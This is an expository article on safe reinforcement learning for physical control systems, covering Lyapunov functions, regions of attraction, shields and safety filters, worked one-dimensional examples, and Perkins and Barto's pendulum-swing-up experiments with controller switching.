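# Safe reinforcement learning by restricting the policy: limits fixed in advance, limits that change during learning, and the use of Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

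## Reinforcement learning, stability and regions of attraction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a system by trying actions and observing the rewards or penalties that follow. If the system is a robot or a vehicle, some actions can damage it. One family of safety methods therefore restricts the agent to certain policies, or to certain actions in each state. Some of these methods fix the limits before learning begins, while others revise them as the agent learns. Most of their guarantees rely on stability theory, a much older subject, and on the Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

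### The agent and its experiments

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model the learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. The agent picks an action available in that state, such as a set of motor torques, and incurs an immediate cost. The environment then moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. Its return is the sum of the costs incurred, with the cost at time t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later costs count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the lowest expected return. Many authors use rewards instead of costs and maximise, which changes only the sign.

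The agent cannot know beforehand which actions are best, so it has to explore by taking actions other than those its current policy rates highest. For machines with continuous commands, this usually means adding random noise to every command. López and Cruz (2026) point out in *Fade to... Red?* that noise drawn afresh at each step makes the motion jerky, which causes vibration and wears out actuators. They recommend noise that varies slowly over time. On a simulated arm driven by noise alone, the slowest-varying noise cut a measure of jerk from 2.35 to 0.12, but it also increased the gripper's average distance from its starting point from 25 cm to 61 cm. Excursions of that size can push an arm into the edge of its workspace, so smoother noise reduces wear but does not guarantee safety.

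Some robots can tolerate damage while they learn, though nobody would want to develop a car this way. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot, built from about $2,200 of parts, that learns to walk in roughly an hour from its own experience. They gave it large motors for its size, joints that cannot make the legs collide, and 3D-printed parts that a user can replace quickly. Even so, they cut the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the hardware. During the project, feet wore down, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked, and a leg broke during a learning run. Ordinary walking loads caused some of this damage, and a missing screw may have contributed to the broken leg.

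Training in simulation avoids the breakages, but a simulator only approximates the real robot. Lupu and colleagues transferred ten simulator-trained policies to the real robot. All ten made it walk in the right direction, but the policy that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot.

### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

A safety claim may concern the learning period, the finished policy, or both. A finished policy can be safe even if training damaged equipment. During learning, the agent's early policies are poor, exploration makes even good policies perform worse, and with many algorithms performance does not improve steadily. These hazards end once learning stops and the agent follows a fixed policy. But Perkins and Barto warn that one still may not know whether the policy is safe in every situation, and that for some criteria the question is undecidable.

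*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field as seeking high reward subject to constraints that hold in both training and deployment. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) argue that existing approaches struggle to satisfy the constraints throughout both periods. Doing so is harder during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that while the dynamics are uncertain, the consequences of every action are uncertain too, even when the action looks routine.

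### Stability and Lyapunov's theorem

Suppose the system obeys x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the action. Under a fixed policy π, the state evolves by x(t+1) = g(x(t)), where g(x) = f(x, π(x)). An equilibrium is a state that g maps to itself, by convention placed at the origin. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions of stability. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories stay within any chosen distance of it, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it.

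Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from states close enough to the equilibrium, which may mean very close. A controller that balances a pole only if it starts within a tenth of a degree of vertical makes the upright position asymptotically stable, but is useless. Engineers therefore want to know the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the system converges to the equilibrium under the given policy. A related notion is the invariant set, which trajectories never leave once they are in it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) treats a system as safe as long as it can still recover, and defines failure as leaving the region of attraction.

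Finding the region of attraction directly would mean following every trajectory forever. With a Lyapunov function, it is enough to check single steps. A Lyapunov function V is a continuous function of the state that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along trajectories, so that V(g(x)) < V(x). Perkins and Barto compare it to energy that the system keeps losing, as a rolling ball loses energy to friction. A sublevel set of V consists of all states where V(x) ≤ c, for some number c. The theorem for discrete time is as follows.

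> Let g be continuous, and let the sublevel set V(x) ≤ c be bounded. If V(g(x)) < V(x) at every nonzero state in that set, then the set is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

The proof begins with a state in the set, where V is at most c. Its successor has a lower V, so the successor is also in the set. Along a trajectory V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were a positive number m, the trajectory would stay forever among the states with V between m and c. Those states form a closed and bounded set without the origin. The drop V(x) − V(g(x)) is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a smallest value above zero. Every step would lower V by at least that much, and V would eventually fall below m, a contradiction. Hence V tends to zero and the state tends to the origin.

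Without boundedness, V could keep decreasing while the state grew without bound. The condition must also cover the whole sublevel set. In discrete time the state jumps from one point to the next, and *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs a Lyapunov function whose sublevel sets are all disconnected. A check limited to the part of a sublevel set inside a box around the origin must therefore also verify that the next state lands in the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its test for neural-network controllers.

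The theorem can prove that a state is inside the region of attraction, but failing its conditions does not prove that a state is outside. The certified region, which is the part proven so far, may therefore be much smaller than the full region.

### One system, two regions

Take a system whose state is a single number:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u(t) between −0.5 and 0.5.

Without control, x grows by 20 per cent a step. Without clipping, the controller u = −0.7x would give x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), halving the state at every step from any starting point. But when |x| exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, the magnitude of −0.7x exceeds 0.5, so the control is clipped to a constant push of 0.5 towards the origin.

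A candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = x². Where |x| is at most 0.71, the state halves, so V falls. For larger positive x, the next state is 1.2x − 0.5, which is positive and is smaller than x exactly when x < 2.5. By symmetry, the same holds for negative states. So V falls at every nonzero state with |x| < 2.5, and the theorem applies to every sublevel set x² ≤ c with c below 6.25. Together these sets fill the open interval from −2.5 to 2.5. A state that starts at 2.5 stays there, since 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and from any higher start the distance to 2.5 grows by 20 per cent a step. The region of attraction is therefore exactly |x| < 2.5.

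Clipping the same controller at 0.2 instead shrinks the region of attraction to |x| < 1, although the system is the same. Clipping now takes effect at |x| of about 0.29. For positive x beyond that, the next state is 1.2x − 0.2, which is smaller than x only when x < 1. From a start at 1.5, the controller clipped at 0.5 brings the state to 1.3, 1.06, 0.77 and 0.43, then halves it at each step. With clipping at 0.2, the state goes to 1.6, 1.72, 1.86 and 2.04, and passes 2.5 on the seventh step.

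Whether 1.5 is a safe state thus depends on the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe safety as a property of states under a fixed policy. The system alone determines only an outer limit, the set of states from which some admissible sequence of actions leads back to the origin. *Ball on a beam* (2010) calls this set the controllability domain and notes that it contains the region of attraction of any admissible feedback law. In the example the controllability domain is |x| < 2.5, because from 2.5 upwards even the full action of −0.5 cannot lower x. The controller clipped at 0.5 has the largest possible region of attraction, and clipping at 0.2 shrinks that region by three-fifths.

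When a learning agent changes its policy, the region of attraction changes too, so an update can leave the current state outside it. A single exploratory action can also move the state out of the region. At x = 2.4 the next state is 2.88 + u, which is below 2.5 only if u is below −0.38. An action drawn uniformly from the permitted range meets that condition 12 per cent of the time. In the other 88 per cent of cases, no later actions can bring the state back to the origin.

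### Where Lyapunov functions come from

In mechanical systems, the obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function is energy. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum with friction, whose total energy changes at the rate −b times the square of its angular velocity, where b is the strength of the damping. Energy therefore never rises, but it doesn't satisfy the strict condition because it momentarily stops falling at the top of each swing, where the velocity is zero. By LaSalle's principle, the pendulum must still settle into a motion along which energy stays constant, and the only such motions are those in which it remains at a resting position.

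For a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t), one can look for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx by choosing a positive definite matrix Q and solving AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. Bof and colleagues prove that a positive definite solution exists exactly when every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value. V then falls by xᵀQx at each step. In the example, A = 0.5 wherever clipping has no effect, and choosing Q = 1 gives P = 4/3.

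Engineers apply this method to nonlinear machines by approximating the dynamics near the equilibrium with a linear model. They design a linear-quadratic regulator, the controller that minimises a quadratic cost for that model, and use its total future cost as V. DFKI's *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)*, documentation from a German AI research centre, does this for a double pendulum balanced upright. It estimates the region of attraction by a sublevel set of V, which is an ellipsoid because V is quadratic. The true region may have a very different shape, so the estimate can be much smaller.

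Reinforcement learning offers a candidate of its own, since many algorithms estimate a value function anyway. With costs this is the cost-to-go J(x), the total cost from state x onwards under the policy. Write r(x) for the cost of the present step and x′ for the next state. Without discounting,

J(x) = r(x) + J(x′), and so J(x′) = J(x) − r(x).

If J is finite and the step cost is positive everywhere except at the origin, J falls at each step by exactly the step cost. (Berkenkamp and colleagues print the corresponding inequality with its sign reversed.) In the example with r(x) = x², the costs near the origin add up to x²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)x², the same function that the linear recipe produced. As Tedrake remarks, a cost-to-go has to fall at one particular rate, while a Lyapunov function can fall at any rate, so the theorem doesn't require a cost-to-go.

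Discounting spoils the argument. Now J(x) = r(x) + γJ(x′), and subtracting this from J(x′) gives

J(x′) − J(x) = (1 − γ)J(x′) − r(x).

So J falls only if the step cost r(x) exceeds (1 − γ)J(x′), and the definition of J does not ensure this. Suppose the example system runs with u = 0, so that x grows by 20 per cent a step, and take r(x) = x² and γ = 0.5. The discounted costs then add up to about 3.57x². This function is finite and positive, but it rises by 44 per cent at every step as the state diverges.

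Even an optimal policy can fail to stabilise a system. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the example of the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with no limits on u and a step cost of x² + u². The policy that minimises the discounted cost stabilises this system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. With a smaller γ, the future growth of x adds less to the discounted cost than the control needed to stop it would.

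A larger discount factor γ does not always improve stability. In a two-dimensional example from *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), the optimal controller is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. It is stable at very low γ because the system is stable without control and the controller barely acts on it. The condition on the step cost holds in this example only for γ of 0.97 or more, so over most of the range the policy is stable but its value function does not prove it.

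The safe course is to treat a learned value function as a candidate Lyapunov function and check separately that it decreases along the system's trajectories. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a discounted cost-to-go as the candidate in their experiments, but their method for learning a region of attraction from data checks the decrease state by state before accepting a region.

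## What is restricted, and when: a way to classify the methods

An a-priori restriction fixes, before learning begins, the set of policies or actions the agent may use, and later data does not change that set. A dynamic restriction applies or revises a limit while the agent runs. This is only a working distinction, and the main surveys divide the field differently. Both kinds of restriction depend on prior knowledge, which each survey puts in a different part of its classification.

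### How the surveys divide the field

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate methods that change the agent's objective from methods that change how it explores. An agent with a changed objective might maximise its worst-case return instead of its average, or accept a lower return for less variance. Changes to exploration rely either on a measure of risk or on external knowledge, such as a good starting point, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice. García and Fernández also argue that an agent in a dangerous setting needs external knowledge, because an agent that explores at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. A good starting point is not enough by itself, because later exploration can lead to states that the initial knowledge did not cover.

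*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods first by the strength of their safety guarantee. Under soft constraints, the agent may try any action and only learns to prefer safe behaviour. Probabilistic guarantees occasionally allow an unsafe action. Hard guarantees exclude unsafe actions in both training and deployment, and 47 of the 620 papers found in the literature search met that standard. The paper subdivides these 47 by whether the method replaces an unsafe action, projects it onto the nearest safe one, or masks it so that the agent cannot choose it. A hard guarantee needs a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and Krasowski and colleagues consider provably safe methods inapplicable where no such model is available.

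Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, first classify methods by their certificate, the function that proves the safety property, which may be a Lyapunov function, a barrier function, or a combination. A barrier function marks off a safe set and limits how fast the state can approach its edge, which keeps trajectories inside the set but does not make them converge. They then classify methods by how the algorithm uses the certificate, for example as a term in the reward, a constraint on the policy, or a filter on actions. They discuss prior knowledge among the drawbacks, objecting that Berkenkamp and colleagues, who expand a region of attraction from data, assume an initial policy already known to be safe. The scheme groups that method with Perkins and Barto's switching among Lyapunov-designed controllers, even though only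 Berkenkamp and colleagues use data to enlarge the permitted set.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest forerunner of the split between fixed and dynamic restrictions. It describes two classes of methods that are safe throughout training. The first defines a subset of the safe policies in advance and projects the policy back whenever it leaves that subset. The second starts from a safe initial policy and extends the subset once it has enough information to confirm that the new policies are safe. Defining the subset in advance requires a lot of prior knowledge. Extending it during training requires less but, according to the paper, makes exploration more conservative.

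One of their own examples, RL-CBF (Cheng and colleagues, 2019), doesn't fit either description neatly. It projects actions using a barrier function, but predicts the effect of each action with a model that it keeps updating from data. It might therefore reject an action early in training and later allow the same action in the same state.

### Two questions inside "dynamic"

The word "dynamic" covers both a fixed limit that takes effect during operation and a limit that changes during learning without any component inspecting individual actions.

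Research on shields has terms for part of this difference. A shield maps each state to the actions permitted there, usually for a system with finitely many states. Its counterpart in continuous control is the safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces or alters any that fail. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes online shielding, which evaluates actions over a limited look-ahead as the agent runs, to avoid computing the shield for every state and action. This only postpones the computation, so whether an action is permitted in a given state stays the same as long as the model and the rule do. Dynamic shielding constructs an approximate safety model while the policy trains, which means that the actions permitted in a given state can change.

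So it helps to ask when the permitted set becomes final and, separately, when the limit takes hold. The answers combine in four ways.

Perkins and Barto fix the restriction in advance by building it into the agent's choices. The agent can only switch among given controllers, which are designed to make any switching policy safe, so nothing has to monitor the agent at run time.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fixes the allowed set in advance, but enforces it at each step. In one example, an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. The software computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. At each step, a mask blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, which was 0.01 in one set of runs and 0.001 in another.

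Berkenkamp and colleagues revise the set during learning and enforce it through the choice of policy. They optimise the policy under a descent condition, which requires each step to lower the Lyapunov function, and they check this condition with a model learned from data. The region where they can verify the condition grows as they collect more data.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-estimates its set of allowed actions, called a shield, from newly generated data and enforces it at each step. When the learner's preferred action is outside the current shield, the agent takes the best-rated action inside it. But the agent must also explore actions outside the shield to collect new data, so the method has to trade safety against exploration.

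| | Limit built into the choice of policy | Limit enforced at each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted set final before learning** | Perkins and Barto | *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* |
| **Permitted set revised during learning** | Berkenkamp and colleagues | *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* |

### A fixed action set is also a set of policies

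The two columns of the table are less far apart than they look. Suppose the permitted set consists of a non-empty set of actions A(s) for each state s, and never changes. It defines a set of policies:

Π_A = { π : in every state s, π chooses only actions from A(s) }.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction with an A(s) based on the largest safe set that is control-invariant, which means that some policy can keep the state inside it forever. A(s) contains the actions after which every possible next state is still in that set. The paper proves that Π_A is then the largest set of policies that never fail, provided the system starts inside the safe set.

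A filter placed between an unrestricted learner and the machine can pass any action in A(s) and replace any other action with one from A(s). The machine then receives only actions from A(s), so the executed policy belongs to Π_A. Every policy in Π_A also passes through the filter unchanged. The filter therefore allows exactly the behaviours in Π_A, and the best achievable return is the same as the best return within Π_A.

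If |x| must never exceed 2.4 in the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −0.5 and 0.5, then A(x) contains every allowed u for which 1.2x + u lies between −2.4 and 2.4. All actions qualify when |x| is at most about 1.58. At x = 2.2, only those at or below −0.24 qualify, and at x = 2.4, only those at or below −0.48. The machine receives the same range of commands whether an engineer writes these bounds into the formula for the policy or lets the learner propose any action and then clips it to the bounds.

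*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shielding to agents that learn from previously recorded data, so there are no actions to intercept while they learn. Its shield limits which policies the agent can learn, whereas shields in online learning limit the states an agent can visit while exploring.

The converse does not hold, since many sets of policies do not come from any A(s). Suppose the agent can move from each of two states, 1 and 2, either to the goal or to the other state. One policy goes from 1 to 2 and from 2 to the goal. Another goes from 2 to 1 and from 1 to the goal. Both policies reach the goal, but any A(s) that permits both also permits moving back and forth between 1 and 2 forever. A Lyapunov function prevents this. With V equal to 2 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 at the goal, the descent condition rules out the move from 2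 to 1, and every remaining policy reaches the goal. However, this also excludes the second policy, even though it reaches the goal.

A limit on expected total cost raises the same difficulty, because a policy may stay within the limit if it takes a risky action in either of two states, but not in both. This limit is among the most popular of the seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). Chow and colleagues, whose work Kushwaha and Biron review, also use a Lyapunov function to handle it.

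### Same behaviour, different costs and training

If a filter and an a-priori restriction allow the same behaviour, the choice between them depends largely on computation and learning. Proving a policy safe in advance can be intractable when the state has many dimensions, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) points out that a robot facing novel surroundings must encode them in its state, which adds more dimensions. A filter that checks safety at run time considers only the current situation, but it must finish each check before the next command is due.

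A filter also raises the question of which action to record for training. Suppose that at x = 2.2 the learner proposes +0.3, the filter sends −0.24 instead, and the state moves to 2.4. The learning algorithm could record either action as the cause. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), on-policy algorithms, which improve a policy using its own recent behaviour, must record the proposal, while off-policy algorithms can record either. The paper also warns that an agent trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. The safety guarantee holds only while the filter is in place.

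Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training with a filter that picks the nearest safe action. The filter can be part of the environment or the last layer of the policy. They prove that the optimal value is the same either way, and that for some algorithms with random policies every training update is identical too. With deterministic policies the updates differ, and both methods suffer from what they call action aliasing, in which different proposals produce the same safe action. In the example, every proposal from −0.24 to 0.5 produces the command −0.24. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate estimate of an action's value is flat across that range, so it gives the learner no direction in which to improve. If the filter is part of the policy, the filter's derivative is zero there, which also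 stops the learning signal.

A common remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the command. In experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy than when it was outside. When both arrangements used suitable remedies, however, putting the filter inside the policy worked as well or better in a range of environments. It needs more computation because the algorithm has to differentiate through the filter.

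Oh and colleagues prove that filtering does not lower the return an agent can eventually reach below that of the best safe policy. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest control-invariant safe set. They say dynamic programming can compute such a filter for at most six continuous state dimensions. Their simulated car had more than 40 dimensions of observation, so they used learned approximations. One filter simulated a backup policy, which is trusted to bring the system back to safety, and checked that the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, while a filter based on a learned estimate of safety allowed some. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of two baselines without a filter.

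The equivalence with Π_A still holds if the filter is overcautious, but Π_A is then smaller, and its best policy may be worse than the best safe policy.

### Four kinds of prior knowledge

The methods in all four cells of the table need some prior knowledge. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) explains that if nothing is known about the dynamics, then for any starting state there are conceivable dynamics that quickly carry the system out of the safe region. Knowledge about stability comes in four kinds, which serve different purposes.

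A Lyapunov function provides a test for single steps. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) notes that such functions are difficult to find for general systems. Using one to choose an action also requires some knowledge of the system's dynamics. In the example, V(x) = x² requires |1.2x + u| to be smaller than |x|, which we can't check without knowing the factor 1.2.

A stabilizing controller gives the engineer actions to take, so it can serve as the learner's initial policy or as its backup policy. But knowing that it stabilizes the origin is not enough to determine how far from the origin it still works, as the example of the controller clipped at 0.2 showed.

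A certified region shows how far the system can safely go, but only under the controller used in the proof, so the region is of little use as a place to retreat to without that controller. Some methods let the agent act freely inside an invariant region, but *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes computing such a region for a complex system as challenging.

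The fourth kind is a dynamics model with error bounds, which limits the states each action can lead to. Engineers can try to derive the other three kinds from it, but the results will be somewhat conservative. Suppose they know only that the factor in the example lies between 1.1 and 1.3. They must then show that the controller clipped at 0.5 lowers |x| even when the factor is 1.3. For positive x large enough to cause clipping, this requires 1.3x − 0.5 < x, which holds for x below 1.67. If the true factor is 1.2, the region of attraction extends to 2.5, but they can prove only the first two thirds of that distance.

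### What the classification cannot settle

The answers to the two questions do not determine how strong a guarantee is. The lava example and Perkins and Barto's design both fix the permitted set in advance, but the former tolerates a chosen level of risk, while the latter makes every switching policy safe. The answers also do not show how many good policies a restriction excludes.

They also cannot show whether the prior knowledge is correct. Suppose the engineers believe that the factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, but it is 1.5. They certify x = 1.5 as safe because it is below 1.67. The true region of attraction ends at 1, and even with the controller's strongest push, the state moves from 1.5 to 1.75 and then to 2.13. A policy class fixed in advance using this model would contain the mistake, and so would a filter that used the same model at every step.

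Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) warn in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* that a region of attraction estimated from an approximate model can contain states outside the real one. They therefore learn the region from experiments on the real system. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the model's errors are as regular as the method assumes.

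## Switching among controllers designed with a Lyapunov function

In Perkins and Barto's design, the agent switches among given controllers instead of setting motor torques itself. Each controller it picks runs the machine for a fixed period, usually one second. Any sequence of choices, even a random one, is safe because every controller lowers the same Lyapunov function from every state outside the goal.

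Kushwaha and Biron call this the earliest work to use Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning. The technical report *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) tests a first version of the idea on a pendulum.

### A limit on the time to the goal

Let T be the set of target states, L a function that is positive outside T, and Δ a fixed positive number. Theorem 1 of Perkins and Barto is as follows.

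> Suppose that from every state s outside T, every available action leads either into T or to a state s′ with L(s′) ≤ L(s) − Δ. Then from any such s, the system enters T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up.

To prove this, let k be L(s)/Δ rounded up, and suppose the system stays outside T for k steps. Each step lowers L by at least Δ, so after k steps L is at most L(s) − kΔ, which is zero or less. Since L is positive outside T, the system must then be in T.

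Unlike the earlier theorem for a single policy, this one requires neither continuity nor a bounded sublevel set, because the fixed Δ prevents the decreases in L from shrinking toward zero. But it guarantees only that the system reaches a target set, not that it converges to a point. It also restricts the system on the way there to states where L is no higher than its starting value.

Suppose the agent controls the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) by switching between the controller u = −0.7x clipped at 0.5 and the same controller clipped at 0.2. Let L(x) = |x|, let T be the states with |x| ≤ 0.1, and let the agent start anywhere with |x| ≤ 0.9. The smallest possible drop in L per step is 0.02, at |x| = 0.9 under the weaker controller, so the theorem guarantees that the agent reaches T within 0.9/0.02 = 45 steps. No sequence of choices actually takes more than 13. If starts ranged up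 to |x| = 1, the theorem would not apply, because the weaker controller does not lower |x| there.

### When descent is only probable

Random disturbances can raise L whatever the controller does, and a designer may also want to offer the agent some actions that do not always lower L. In both cases, Theorem 2 guarantees that the system reaches T with probability 1 if two conditions hold. First, L never exceeds some number U outside T. Second, at each step the agent has a probability of at least q of choosing a suitable action, regardless of what happened before. An action is suitable if it has a probability of at least p of bringing the system into T or lowering L by Δ.

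For the proof, let n be U/Δ rounded up. From any state, n descents in a row bring the system into T, and the probability of such a run is at least (pq)ⁿ. If time is divided into blocks of n steps, the probability that m blocks pass without a complete run is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which shrinks exponentially to zero as m grows.

There is no longer a fixed deadline, and the worst case can be extremely slow. In two designs from Perkins and colleagues, a trusted controller takes over from the learner with a fixed probability at each step. The first design lets the learner do anything in between, while the second forbids it to raise L. In the first, the learner may undo all progress whenever it acts, so the trusted controller may need n turns in a row. In the second, n turns in total are enough. With n = 10 and a takeover probability of 0.2, the second design needs at most 50 steps on average,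 while the first may need about 12 million.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

Perkins and Barto first tested the method on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance. Its angle from upright is θ and its angular velocity is ω. With length, mass and gravity all set to 1, its angular acceleration is sin θ + u, where u is the motor's torque. The torque limit is 0.225, enough to hold the pendulum only about 13 degrees from hanging straight down, so the motor has to swing it back and forth to build up energy.

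The pendulum's mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω².

This is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. If the motor switches off at any other state where E is exactly 2, the pendulum swings up by itself and gradually approaches the upright position. The task thus reduces to reaching an energy of 2, and L = 2 − E can serve as the Lyapunov function. Differentiating E gives

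dE/dt = −ω sin θ + ω(sin θ + u) = ωu,

so a push in the direction of motion always adds energy.

Always pushing that way at full strength does not quite satisfy Theorem 1. At some angles the torque and gravity cancel, and a pendulum almost at rest near one of them could gain hardly any energy in a second, so no fixed Δ would work for every state. The energy-raising controller therefore halves its torque near those angles, which keeps the acceleration away from zero. The velocity then cannot stay near zero for the whole second, so the energy gain has a minimum that does not depend on the starting state.

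The experiments use five controllers. Two raise the pendulum's energy, one at full strength and one at half strength. Two apply a constant torque, one +0.225 and the other −0.225. The last is a linear-quadratic regulator clipped at the torque limit, which can pull the pendulum upright and hold it there, but only from nearby states.

Four experiments give the agent progressively less prior knowledge. Experiment 1 offers only the energy-raising controllers, so every choice decreases the Lyapunov function. Experiment 2 adds the constant torques, and Experiment 3 offers the constant torques alone. In all three, the motor stops driving the pendulum once its energy reaches 2, and the pendulum coasts to the goal. Experiment 4 removes this help, so the agent must steer the pendulum to within 0.01 of the upright resting state. This target was extremely hard to hit with the constant torques alone,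 so Perkins and Barto added the regulator.

Each experiment consisted of 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials with Sarsa(λ), which estimates the cost of each action from the agent's experience. In learning trials, the agent picked a controller at random 10 per cent of the time. A test trial without learning or exploration followed each learning trial. Every trial began with the pendulum hanging at rest and timed out after 900 one-second steps.

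| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controllers** | Energy-raising | Energy-raising and constant | Constant | Constant and regulator |
| **Descent guaranteed at every step** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **First 10 test trials that reached the goal** | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| **Average time, first 10 test trials** | 25.4 s | 70.7 s | 222 s | 584 s |
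| **Average time, last 1,000 test trials** | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 19.5 s | 18.7 s |
| **Average time, last 1,000 learning trials** | 21.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.4 s | 22.3 s |
| **Longest learning trial** | 34.6 s | 80.9 s | 171 s | Timed out |
| **Longest test trial** | 35.2 s | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

With guaranteed descent, every trial reached the goal. Even the first ten test trials took about as long as the full-strength energy controller takes alone (24.8 seconds), and learning then cut the time by about 15 per cent. In Experiment 4, about half of the first ten test trials failed. Some agents with little prior knowledge developed policies that would have driven the pendulum's speed towards infinity, so the simulation capped the speed.

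The agent in Experiment 2 had both of the safe controllers but still failed some tests, because it was not required to use them. It could apply the same constant torque forever, which can put the pendulum on a repeating path that never reaches an energy of 2. In learning trials, random exploration eventually breaks such a pattern, so Theorem 2 applies. Test trials have no exploration, so the guarantee does not hold. Perkins and Barto give q as 0.1, the exploration rate, but a random choice picks an energy-raising controller only half the time, so the guaranteed value is 0.05. The theorem holds with either value.

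The pendulum stays within the energy limit in all of the first three experiments, so that limit does not distinguish them. Even in Experiment 3, where the agent has no energy-raising controllers, coasting from an energy of 2 keeps the pendulum from exceeding that value. Guaranteed descent on the Lyapunov function also ensures that the pendulum reaches the goal.

### Why steady descent costs time

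After learning, the order of the four experiments reversed. The agent with the most prior knowledge averaged 21.0 seconds in its last test trials, and the agent with the least averaged 18.7.

Most of the difference follows from the formula dE/dt = ωu. A pendulum with an energy of 0.5 passes the bottom of its swing at a velocity of 1, where full torque adds energy at a rate of 0.225 per second. Near the end of the swing, where the velocity has fallen to 0.1, the same torque adds energy at a tenth of that rate. The pendulum therefore gains little energy during the time it spends near the turning points. Pushing with the motion lengthens this time, because on the way up the push works against gravity and delays the turn.

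A faster policy pushes against the motion shortly before the pendulum reverses direction. This loses only a little energy because the pendulum is moving slowly, and the pendulum then spends more of its time at high speed. The descent condition rules out even this brief loss. The agent in Experiment 1 instead switched from the full-strength controller to the half-strength one, which let gravity turn the pendulum round sooner and gave part of the same benefit.

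Coasting accounts for the rest of the difference. The agent in Experiment 4 could keep accelerating the pendulum after its energy reached 2 and brake it near the top. The agent in Experiment 3 had no descent condition but still coasted, and its final average was 19.5 seconds. This suggests that forced descent accounts for about 1.5 seconds of the 2.3-second difference between Experiments 1 and 4, and coasting for about 0.8. Perkins and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2000. The least restrictive of their three designs performed worst at first but best in the end, when it beat a fixed energy-raising controller by about 6 per cent.

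The reversal appears only once exploration stops. In the last 1,000 learning trials, when one choice in ten was still random, Experiment 1 averaged 21.2 seconds and Experiment 4 averaged 22.3. Exploration does little harm when it only picks at random between two good controllers, but a random constant torque can spoil a swing. The restriction may therefore slow a machine that must keep exploring little or not at all.

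### A pendulum that never settles

In Experiments 5 and 6, random disturbances repeatedly shift the pendulum's position, and the agent has to keep it within 0.5 radians of upright for as much of each 999-second trial as possible. The agent in Experiment 5 chooses among three controllers that differ only inside this upright zone, where they apply positive, negative or zero torque. Outside the zone, all three raise the pendulum's energy if it is below 2 and brake the pendulum if it is above 2. The agent in Experiment 6 chooses among the same three torques everywhere and has to learn to bring the pendulum upright.

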